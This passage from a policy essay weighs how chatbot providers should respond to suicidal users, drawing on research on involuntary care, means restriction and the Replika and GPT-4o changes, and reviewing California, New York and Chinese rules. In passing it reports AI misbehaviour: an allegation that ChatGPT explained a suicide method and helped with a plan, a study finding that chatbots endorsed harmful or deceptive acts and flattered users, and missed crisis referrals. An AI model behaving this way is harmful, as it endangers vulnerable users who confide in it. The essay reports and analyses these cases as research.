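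Common Sense Media suspects that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI may have designed them that way to spare parents false alarms, but parents would not be alerted when a teenager opens a new account during a crisis. The group also found that ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the conversations that warranted it. Caution about false alarms cannot explain that failure, because showing a helpline number has almost no downside.

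Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version either, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

### What a long history adds

A provider could reply that a doctor sees a patient for an hour, whereas a chatbot may have talked to her every night for a year. People may also be franker with software. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who thought their interviewer was automated reported less fear of opening up, and showed more sadness, than those who thought they were talking to a person. In a study of 35 visits to British family doctors, only four patients raised everything they had meant to.

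Clinicians miss a great deal. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. Most patients are rated low risk, so this group can account for most of the deaths even if only a small fraction of them die by suicide. The figure therefore doesn't mean the staff were careless, but it does show that a final interview may reveal little.

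A chatbot also lacks information that clinicians have. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, earlier attempts and self-injury are the best predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Users may also keep several accounts, delete chats or write fiction, so their chat histories can be incomplete or misleading. More data would not necessarily improve prediction, since the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed often used detailed medical records and still predicted poorly. Testing whether chat histories work better would require linking them to hospital and death records, which would itself seriously intrude on users' privacy.

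A user's history is more useful for showing that they have changed. If the man in Case B used to log off at eleven and now types until five in the morning, the provider can see that without predicting anything. It can also ask him why, as with the porter who works nights.

### The cost in privacy

The software in the example has to examine the conversations of all 800 million users to find the 1.2 million who have shown signs that they may be suicidal. It also flags about 8 million people who have shown no such signs, and if staff review every flag, strangers will read what those people wrote in private. Some users will stop writing about their worst thoughts once they know this, just as some students keep quiet around university counsellors.

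Hanson reports that nearly a dozen American states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. Several require "evidence-based methods", though she knows of no highly accurate method of predicting suicidal intent that works at scale outside clinical settings. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Oregon's law also covers the user's intent, which a company can often only infer.

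But laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act treat an inference about someone's mental state as health data and heavily restrict what companies may do with it. A company that looks harder for suicidal users therefore creates more of the data that these laws discourage it from collecting.

Privacy protections also make the detectors harder to improve. One way to anonymize medical records under American law is to remove 18 kinds of identifying detail, but Hanson points out that this often removes the context a model needs to learn from. If developers keep the context, a capable model may be able to work out who wrote the text. Where privacy law lets people withhold or withdraw consent, those who do may be the people whose language the detector most needs to learn.

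Legislators could ease the conflict by allowing providers to look for signs of danger only to protect users, and by banning them from using the results for advertising or passing them to insurers and employers. Even without such a law, providers can delete a flag once a reviewer has cleared it, and they can let software respond to most flags so that no person reads those chats.

### What a flag can justify

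When only 12% of a detector's flags are correct, it flags more than seven people wrongly for every one it flags correctly. The provider should therefore respond to an unchecked flag in a way that wrongly flagged people would hardly mind, such as with a helpline banner, a more careful style of reply or a direct question about how the user is doing.

A pause is harder to justify. Under the earlier threshold formula, which used invented numbers, an hour's pause was justified if the chance of danger was above 10%, so 12% only just passes. But 12% overstates the danger, because it is the share of flagged users who have shown signs of planning or intent, and most of them will never attempt suicide. Pausing on every flag would also cut off 9 million people a week, far more than any company could follow up within the hour. Software should start a pause automatically only when a user has stated a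 plan and has the means or a time in mind. A person should review every other flag before a pause begins.

No classifier score can justify a suspension, however many programs agree on it. Clear and convincing evidence means a probability of roughly 75%. Even among people just out of hospital after self-harm, only about 17% of those flagged by the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed die by suicide within a year. To suspend someone, a provider has to rely on what a qualified person has learned by talking to that person.

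The software can reliably flag the woman in Case A as a first step, because she has said plainly that she wants to die. The flag is a good reason to ask her whether she has a plan. The man in Case B may never set off a suicide detector. The provider's best evidence about him is the timing of his messages, which can support a night-time limit.

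## What happens to people who are compelled or cut off

Even a provider that could identify every user in danger would still need to know whether restricting their access helps them. Psychiatry has long had the same problem with involuntary hospitalization. It is hard to tell whether it helps by comparing patients hospitalized against their will with patients doctors let go, because doctors try to hospitalize the people in most danger, and those people may do worse afterwards even if the hospital helped them. A Swedish study, *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, reviewed earlier research and found that most studies reported a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, while a few reported a lower risk or no difference. Most of the studies had selection bias, small samples or no comparison group.

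### When the choice of doctor decides

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by using the roughly random assignment of patients to doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone arrives at an emergency department there for a possible involuntary hospitalization, the next free doctor takes the most urgent case on the list. That doctor can have the patient held for up to five days. Doctors near the strict end of the range hospitalized about 93% of the people they saw, and those near the lenient end 64%, so for some patients the outcome depended on which doctor was free.

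The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. It compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times, and found that strict and lenient doctors saw similar people. The extra hospitalizations are therefore the most likely cause of any later differences in how those patients fared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict doctor hospitalizes 90% of patients and a lenient one 60%, and that 1.9% of the strict doctor's patients die within three months, against 1.6% of the lenient doctor's. The effect of one extra hospitalization is then:

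(1.9% − 1.6%) / (90% − 60%) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

Emanuel and colleagues studied patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. If released, about 1.1% of them would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalization seems to have raised that figure to about 2.1%. It also seems to have raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

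These figures apply only to borderline patients, who made up about 43% of the sample. The method cannot show what would have happened to patients whom every doctor would hospitalize, because none of them were released. They may well benefit from hospitalization. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a research review, describes a study of American veterans who had come to a hospital suicidal. Among those who had attempted suicide within the past day, the ones who were hospitalized made fewer attempts over the following year. Hospitalization made no such difference for veterans who had only had suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old. This study is weaker evidence because it relied on existing records and had nothing like random assignment, but it fits the idea that compulsion helps most when the danger is clearest.

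Allegheny County's doctors hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated, a high rate. Emanuel and colleagues think a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital made doctors more cautious. In places where doctors hospitalize fewer people, patients whose cases are borderline are probably in greater danger and might gain more from hospitalization.

The blogger deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objected that the groups differed in how ill they were, and that deaths and violent charges are too rare to support such a strong claim. The study compared everyone the strict doctors saw with everyone the lenient doctors saw, and those groups were alike in the traits the county recorded. The first objection is therefore weaker here than against a simple comparison of hospitalized and released patients, where it would be decisive. The second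 objection is stronger, because the result on deaths probably rests on a few dozen extra deaths in nearly ten years. The method also assumes that strict doctors affect their patients only by hospitalizing them, which nobody can test directly.

Emanuel and colleagues found some evidence of how hospitalization might do harm. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the following quarter. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points within a month. They found no good evidence that patients died because their tolerance for drugs had dropped in hospital. They also cite earlier work in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later.

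A suspended chatbot user will not usually lose a job or a home, so a provider should not expect effects of this size. The finding about borderline cases is more relevant, because a provider that lowers its threshold for suspending people will mostly add users about whom reasonable reviewers disagree. In Allegheny County, compulsion appears to have hurt the patients whom some doctors would have held and others would have sent home.

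### Compulsory treatment at home

Conditional access to a chatbot is more like a community treatment order than detention in hospital. A patient on such an order lives at home but must accept conditions, such as regular appointments. In England and Wales, doctors can recall the patient to hospital for up to 72 hours, but nobody may forcibly medicate them at home.

Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, tested these orders in a randomized trial. They recruited 336 people with psychosis who were in hospital involuntarily and whose doctors thought them suitable for supervision outside it. They assigned half to leave on a community treatment order and half to leave under Section 17 leave, an older arrangement that also lets doctors recall a patient but usually lasts days instead of months. The first spell of compulsion outside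 hospital lasted a median of 183 days in the community treatment order group and 8 days in the Section 17 group.

Within a year, 36% of each group had gone back into hospital, and the groups did not differ in symptoms or everyday functioning. Burns and colleagues concluded that nothing they found justified such a large loss of liberty.

The trial compared long compulsion with short compulsion and had no group that was free of it. Some patients did not get their assigned treatment, as 40 people in the short group later moved to a community treatment order and 35 in the long group never started one. That would make the groups look more alike than they should, although leaving these patients out gave similar results. The figures are compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the risk of readmission to a 33% rise. Because patients had to agree to take part, those who most resented supervision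 may be missing.

Later research has mostly supported the trial's findings. A follow-up after 36 months still found no benefit, according to the National Elf Service's *Community treatment orders still don’t work at 36 months*. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* summarises a 2018 review of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence that compulsory community treatment keeps people out of hospital. Beaglehole, Newton-Howes and colleagues (2023), in *The association between Compulsory Community Treatment Order status and mortality*, followed 14,726 New Zealand patients and found that their death rate was 29% higher while they were on an order than while they were off one. The study gives no sign that orders saved lives, but it does not show that they caused deaths either, because doctors probably impose them when patients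 are most ill.

In *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders*, Bull, Sara and colleagues (2026) compared 5,506 people in New South Wales who left hospital on an order with 9,761 who went into voluntary care. The orders made no difference to readmissions overall. Among people on orders, those with schizophrenia or a similar psychosis had 33% lower odds of returning to hospital than those with other conditions, and Bull and colleagues suggest targeting orders at this group. But the 33% figure doesn't compare them with similar patients who had no order, and people with these psychoses also had 28% lower odds of returning across the whole sample. The difference may therefore have more to do with the illness than with the order.

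If a few days of night-time limits have not helped the man in Case B, research on community orders gives a provider little reason to expect that six months of them will. The research does not show whether a few days of limits are better than none.

### Barriers that save lives

The best case for interrupting someone comes from research on means restriction, the practice of making lethal methods harder to reach. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of places where many people had killed themselves, mostly bridges. At the sites that restricted access, for instance with a barrier, there were 645 suicides in about 132 site-years before the restriction and 129 in 145 site-years after it. After allowing for differences between the studies, Too and colleagues estimated that restricting access,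 without other interventions, cut suicides at a site by 91%.

One worry is that people will go elsewhere. Suicides at nearby sites of the same type fell by 1% (95% confidence interval from a 28% fall to a 38% rise). At places of a different or unspecified type they rose by 19%, but that could easily be chance. Suicides by the same method fell by 23% overall.

*Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* describes an earlier, less reassuring analysis, which found that suicides fell by 86% where barriers went up but rose by 44% at nearby sites, for a net fall of 28%. Much of that rise came from one city, where suicides at other bridges increased by 63% in the first years. The researchers who had reported this increase later blamed it on news coverage of bridge suicides and found that it had not lasted. In the long run, suicides at those other bridges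 fell by 20%.

Six of the studies that Too and colleagues pooled also counted suicides by every method, and the total hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against barriers than it looks, because suicides at well-known sites make up only about 1% of all suicides in Australia, so even a perfect barrier would barely affect the total. Restrictions on common methods can have a visible effect on a whole country. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reviews and found that bans on the most dangerous pesticides had reduced suicide rates. Smaller packs of a common painkiller led to fewer hospital admissions for self-poisoning, but the results for deaths were mixed. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and the reviews of barriers repeatedly covered the same few sites. Still, the effect at those sites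 is so large that better research methods would be unlikely to erase it.

Barriers probably work because a suicidal crisis is often short. Emanuel and colleagues cite research finding that most people who kill themselves planned it only very briefly. Someone who finds one method blocked may not look for another before the crisis passes.

### Whether a chatbot is more like a bridge or a friend

A chatbot cannot kill anyone by itself, but it comes closest to being a lethal means when it explains a suicide method or helps with a plan, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. Refusing to answer is most like putting a barrier on a bridge, which stops people from jumping but still lets them cross. Suspending the user also blocks harmless uses, just as closing the bridge would stop people from crossing.

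Barriers also don't require anyone to predict who is suicidal, because they are there for everyone, and hardly anyone loses anything by them. The same is true of refusing to describe suicide methods, apart from some inconvenience to nurses and crime writers. A suspension, by contrast, requires the provider to predict which users are at risk, and those users lose their access.

For the woman in Case A, the chatbot is mainly company, so pausing her access would not work like a barrier. Research on means restriction suggests asking her to put dangerous things out of reach or give them to someone else for a while. The chatbot can ask her to do this only while it is still talking to her.

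A pause might still help by stopping harmful replies or calming people down, but studies of bridges did not test either effect. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the pause in the PAUSE Act is meant to interrupt rumination, the habit of going over the same painful thoughts. Even putting helpline signs where people are in danger has little research behind it. Only one of the 17 studies that Too and colleagues found had tested encouragement to seek help without other measures.

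A chatbot can give a user both dangerous information and comfort, sometimes in the same conversation. A provider can usually block the dangerous information without taking away the comfort. The evidence on barriers is therefore strong support for refusing to give out lethal information, but much weaker support for stopping the chatbot from replying at all.

### The month Replika changed

Companies have already cut people off from AI companions, though seldom to protect the users who lost them. The best-documented case began on February 3, 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The authority cited reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide.

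*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed the update. Companions that had returned a user's flirting now answered, "let's change the subject." Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Some wrote that they were in crisis or heartbroken, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February restore their old companion.

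De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this research as showing that posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%. The sudden timing makes it likely that the update caused the rise. But contented users had less reason to post, and a post about despair may be partly a protest. The figure does not show how many people became ill, or whether they were still ill in April.

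The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, who said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who join a forum about an app are probably among its most devoted users, so these respondents don't represent everyone who tries it, though they may be fairly typical of the people a suspension would hurt most.

Replika's users could still log in and talk, but many were upset because their companion seemed to have become somebody else. De Freitas and colleagues call this a break in the companion's identity, and expected that even a new feature could cause one if it made the companion colder. A provider that switches off memory or a persona could cause the same kind of break.

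### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many people were also attached to GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, brought it back after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Withdrawing GPT-4o was therefore at least partly the kind of product repair that a provider should prefer to restricting individuals, but it shows that such repairs can also hurt people.

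Wu collected 61,846 posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. Users wrote about their relationship with the model, whether the replacement was good enough, and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably. In a smaller sample, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment or companionship in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, and some objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

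Neither study can show how many users were glad that GPT-4o was removed or never noticed, because a hashtag that means "keep GPT-4o" attracts people who want to keep it. Neither measured anyone's health. Users also said that the newer models were cold and robotic, but according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study had tested such claims.

Distress at losing a chatbot is also hard to interpret. It could be grief for something that was doing the person good, or it could resemble a heavy drinker's withdrawal in the first week without alcohol, in which case it is not a reason to keep using the chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who regarded the attachment itself as a safety problem, because a model that is very good at responding to feelings can lead people to fight its removal. Posts written in the first angry days are not enough to distinguish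 grief from withdrawal, which would take a study that followed people for months.

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a more targeted approach. When a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-chat, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In principle this is a good compromise, because the user keeps talking and gets safer replies. But it changes the companion just when the user is most upset, and Wu reports that it became another part of the dispute. OpenAI had announced the switching at the start of the month. If it had also shown a notice in the chat at the moment of the switch, users would at least have known what was happening.

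### Teenagers who lose a companion

Character.AI went further than OpenAI when it ended open-ended chats for everyone under 18 in late 2025. The company gave almost four weeks' notice and limited teenagers' daily chat time in the meantime, starting at two hours. It remains unclear how the change affected their mental health.

Most of the evidence on how teenagers react to such losses comes from what they write online. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to be by or about teenagers and discussed relationships with AI companions. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also lost schoolwork and friendships, and trouble stopping. Some teenagers felt guilt or grief about a companion they knew was software. Outages and app changes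 could affect them like trouble in a relationship.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend targeted measures: control over what the companion remembers, firmer limits on unwanted romantic or sexual role play, a way to take past chats elsewhere, and both technical and emotional help for people who want to leave. These are sensible, and most would suit adults too. But the recommendations are the researchers' own, and they did not ask teenagers whether they would prefer these measures to a ban. They also searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, so the sample leaves out most teenagers who use companions without much trouble. They used a language model to guess the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams. When they checked 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it had missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

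Many of these teenagers wanted to stop and could not. For them, an imposed limit might be a relief. A provider could identify such users by asking each user, before it sets a limit, whether they have already tried to cut down.

### Second accounts and rival products

Closing a user's account may protect them less than a barrier on a bridge would. Barriers prevent suicides partly because most people they stop do not go to another bridge, whereas a chatbot user who wants to carry on needs only another email address to open a new account.

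OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, to stop misuse, not to protect her. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting. Nobody knows whether the ban delayed her, angered her or made no difference. One case cannot show how often banned users return, but this one shows that a ban can leave a company knowing less about someone it had thought dangerous. If the provider in Case B closes the man's account and he opens a new one, it will lose the record showing that he used to sleep at night.

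Other users switch to another company. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with AI, found that when apps such as Character.AI and Replika tightened their filters, people often asked for or recommended alternatives, mostly ones with looser moderation. The posts do not show how many people switched. But people who leave over a safety rule will tend to choose a product without it, just as some Swedish gamblers who had excluded themselves went on to use foreign sites.

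How much this matters depends on how many people move and how much worse the new product is. Let d be the share of restricted users who switch to another chatbot, and m the danger of the new chatbot as a multiple of the danger of the old one. If those who stop altogether face no further danger from chatbots, the share of the original danger that remains is:

d × m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users switch to a chatbot that is one and a half times as dangerous. The restriction then reduces the total danger to 60% of its original level. If 60% switch to one that is twice as dangerous, the total rises to 120%. The formula also leaves out whatever good the old chatbot was doing, which makes it too favourable to restrictions.

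Mild limits probably cause less switching to other chatbots than long suspensions do. A man who cannot chat between midnight and seven has a reason to wait until morning for his usual chatbot, but if he is suspended for three months, he has a strong reason to look elsewhere. Nobody has measured this difference among chatbot users. A provider cannot see what its former customers do on a rival's app, though it could ask them when they come back.

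### The comparison that matters most

None of these studies randomly assigned people in distress to either a pause or more conversation with a supportive chatbot. Doctors in Pennsylvania were choosing between a locked ward and release, and Replika removed a feature for everyone at once. Providers are therefore guessing whether they pause suicidal users or keep talking to them.

A trial could settle much of this. A provider could invite users to join while they are well and explain that, if they ever seem to be in danger, it will randomly assign them to one of two groups. Both groups would see the same crisis information and get a call from a trained person. One group would also have its access paused briefly, while the other would keep a chatbot that follows the best available guidance. Any difference between the groups would then come from the pause itself. An independent committee should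 be able to stop the trial early, as one could in the trial of community treatment orders.

The trial would have to be large, because even among people who say they want to die, few will seriously harm themselves in any given month. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who come to harm, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. If 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other harmed themselves, each group would need about 10,800 people, far more than most psychiatric trials enroll. But if OpenAI's estimate is right, about a hundred times that many people show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT in a week. A trial measuring a less severe outcome, such as whether the person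 spoke to anyone within a day, would need fewer people.

A provider could also use the Allegheny County method. If it sends each flagged conversation to whichever reviewer is free, some reviewers will pause users more readily than others. Comparing everyone the strict reviewers saw with everyone the lenient ones saw would show the effect of the extra pauses, though again only for borderline cases. The hard part is finding out how people fared without linking their chats to hospital records. A survey would miss people who had died or were too unwell to answer, so the provider would have to check whether one group had more non-responders.

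## How current laws and company practices measure up

Legislators and companies have had to choose without such a trial. Most have settled for showing a crisis-line number, which needs little justification. A few have gone further, and California came fairly close to requiring companies to stop a suicidal user's chat.

### The PAUSE Act

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, in February 2026. Under her first draft, if a user credibly expressed an intention to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot had to acknowledge the distress, give contact details for the US crisis line 988, and say that a pause might follow. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot had to stop replying for 20 minutes. It could then resume even if no one had reviewed the conversation.

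In April Pellerin replaced the 20 minutes with human review. The amended bill applies when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to cause harm, judged in context and not by keywords alone. The word "desire" makes this broad enough to cover someone who wants to die but has no plan. That justifies a warning, but an automatic stop should require a plan and either a means or a time. The bill also doesn't address whether the chatbot is making the user worse.

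Each company must publish a policy on how it responds to these statements, which helps users who would otherwise keep quiet because they don't know the rules. The policy covers ending a pause, suspending or cancelling the account, and notifying contacts or authorities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read these measures as optional, while staff at the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, read them as required in every policy. On either reading, the company decides when to use them, so it could cancel an account whenever a user makes a second statement and still comply.

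After the first statement, the chatbot must encourage the user to contact a person, display the 988 details, and warn that a second statement within 72 hours will stop the chat. This warning gives fair notice, but it also shows a suicidal user what not to type. The woman in Case A might learn on Monday that repeating herself will end the chat, and so not mention on Wednesday that she has a plan. Waiting for a second statement also prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because a novelist writing about a suicidal character will probably set off the detector twice in an afternoon.

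A second statement stops the chatbot's replies at once. The screen shows a fixed message that acknowledges the user's distress, explains that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination, and repeats the 988 details. The pause lasts until a "human moderator" has reviewed the statements in context, chosen what to do under the company's policy, and written down why. Any employee or agent of the company can be the moderator. The bill doesn't require the moderator to have training or to talk to the user, though talking to her is the step most likely to show whether she is in danger.

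### A pause with no deadline

The amended bill sets no deadline for the review. How much this matters depends on how many moderators a company employs. The number of people waiting at any moment is:

people waiting = new pauses per hour × average wait in hours

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 Californians an hour trigger a pause. If each waits an hour for a moderator's review, about 80 people are cut off at any moment. If each waits a day, 1,920 are. If the moderators can clear only 70 cases an hour, the queue grows by 1,680 people a week and the waits keep getting longer. This could not have happened under the first draft, because every pause ended after 20 minutes.

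The penalties would encourage a cautious company to pause too many people's chats and to be slow to resume them. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company would break the law by failing to pause a chat or by resuming it too early, but not by taking a week to review it.

The bill also gives the user no appeal and no way to tell the moderator that, for example, she was quoting a song. During a pause, the company may not call the pause a punishment or give the user any "diagnosis, labeling, or assessment of the user's risk levels." The motive is kind, since a frightened person gains nothing from reading that a company considers her high-risk. But she cannot correct an assessment she isn't allowed to see. The moderator must record the basis for the decision, though the bill gives the user no right to read that record.

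A company could quote the user's own words to give its reasons without breaking this rule. It could tell her that she wrote twice this week that she wants to die and that a person will read her messages within the hour, and explain how to reply if the company has misunderstood. The ban also applies only during the pause, so a later notice of suspension could explain more, though the bill doesn't require that notice.

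The bill could have combined the better features of the two drafts, the first's time limit and the second's human judgement, by ending each pause automatically after an hour unless a trained person renewed it. It would also have produced useful evidence by requiring companies, from 2028, to report how long each pause lasted and what they did afterwards.

The Assembly passed the bill in May 2026, but three Senate hearings scheduled for June were cancelled at Pellerin's request. The legislative session ended on August 31, so the bill is almost certainly dead, though legislators could reintroduce it.

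### Laws that require a referral

California already had a milder law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from offering companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing them from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made.

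The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads SB 243 as covering only platforms that offer several chatbots. If courts agree, a company with a single general-purpose chatbot could avoid the law's duties, even though the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include such a product. The PAUSE Act would have covered anyone who makes a companion chatbot available.

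New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. They must remind adults as well as children that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. But the law covers fewer products, only those that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. California's cable and broadband association wanted the PAUSE Act to use this definition because it separates companions from ordinary tools. However, people confide in ordinary tools too. The woman in Case A might be using an assistant that has never asked her an unprompted question about her feelings, and this definition would not cover it.

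Neither law requires a company to restrict anyone, so neither needs much of a review or appeal process. Their weakness is that they mostly require what chatbots already do. Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested suggested outside help, but few replies included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it, and neither law requires one.

Because the man in Case B has not mentioned suicide, SB 243 gives him no protection, and New York's law only requires the provider to remind him that he is talking to software.

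### Adam's Law

The California Senate passed Adam's Law 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4, according to the State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with other bills covered in LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law protects users under 18, and most of its duties begin in July 2027, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

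Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. The chatbot may not send push notifications, and it generally may not use earlier conversations in later ones, though the rule is looser for users aged 16 and over. Letting parents adjust the limits allows for differences between families.

The limits still have some odd effects. The law makes no exception for a crisis, so a girl who first mentions suicide in the last minute of her second hour could lose the chat moments later. A company can soften this by keeping a crisis line on the screen, but the law should have specified what to do. A teenager whose parents refuse to link an account cannot change the settings. An emancipated 17-year-old appears to have nobody who can change them, because the law does not count his parents as parents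 for this purpose.

These limits may also affect adults. A company must either determine its users' ages, mainly from signals sent by phones and app stores, or give everyone the protections for children. If it does the latter, adults are limited to one-hour sessions until the company actually knows they are not children. The limit would give the man in Case B some sleep, but it would apply because the company hadn't confirmed his age, not because of his situation.

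When a company decides that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked (unless that could put the child in serious danger), give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. The legislators' press release describes the law as requiring notice to a parent in these cases, but the text appears to let the company choose the crisis line instead. Some choice makes sense, because a parent may be the reason the child is in danger. If the company notifies a parent, it must also tell the child, which is more notice than the PAUSE Act would have required its moderator to give anyone.

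Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward," but it leaves out the measure they are asking a court to impose, which is to end any conversation about self-harm automatically. The legislature instead chose to regulate how the chatbot behaves. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romance, discouraging breaks, using praise "disproportionate to the context", or discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

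Adults would benefit from these changes too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering systems more, so a company that relies on customer satisfaction may never notice the problem. Of the protections in Adam's Law, the man in Case B most needs the ban on excessive praise, but he is too old for the law to cover him.

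The law has some useful provisions for relatives. Anyone may report a danger to a child directly to the company through a public channel. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats, it must tell a parent where practicable and preserve the child's account and the relevant records for at least three years. Children and their parents can sue over actual harm, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Independent auditors will check compliance, but the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

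Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminder every three hours, and seems to do so six months before the replacement rules start. California laws normally take effect on January 1, and nothing in the text delays the repeal, but the replacement rules start on July 1, 2027. Between those dates, companies may have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

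### China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more forceful approach in draft rules for AI that imitates human personality. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would also have to watch for extreme emotions and dependence, intervene when they found them, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Later versions may differ.

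Having a person take over is better in principle than a pause, because the user is never left without a reply. The draft's references to extreme emotion and dependence could also cover the man in Case B. But those terms are so vague that a company could apply them to anyone who is grieving or in love. Contacting a relative the user has not chosen can also do lasting harm.

The approach would need a very large staff. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If a company of that size had a person take over each of those conversations for half an hour, the work would take about 675,000 hours a week, or nearly 17,000 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. The company would also lose some of the users it wanted to help, since many people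 tell a chatbot things because no person is listening.

### What OpenAI does

OpenAI uses software to look for content that breaks its rules, accepts reports from users, and has staff who "may review flagged content." It can then issue a warning, limit access or close the account. Its policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any previous violations as the factors it considers. These are reasons for punishing someone, and none of them concerns the user's state of mind, how long a restriction should last, or whether it would help. Because OpenAI also prohibits using its services for suicide or self-harm, its written policy treats a user in despair much like other rule-breakers, such as spammers.

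OpenAI has been gentler in practice than its policy suggests. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis lines and that the company, citing privacy, did not refer cases of self-harm to the police. Keeping the police out probably makes people more willing to speak, but it also means OpenAI may do nothing more for an adult who ignores the crisis line.

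OpenAI involves parents more readily. It offers alerts to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, although *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts did not work. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to also notify linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

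OpenAI was slower to look for users in distress. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reposted by MIT Media Lab, reports that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It only later began reminding users to take breaks, although such reminders require no diagnosis or reviewer.

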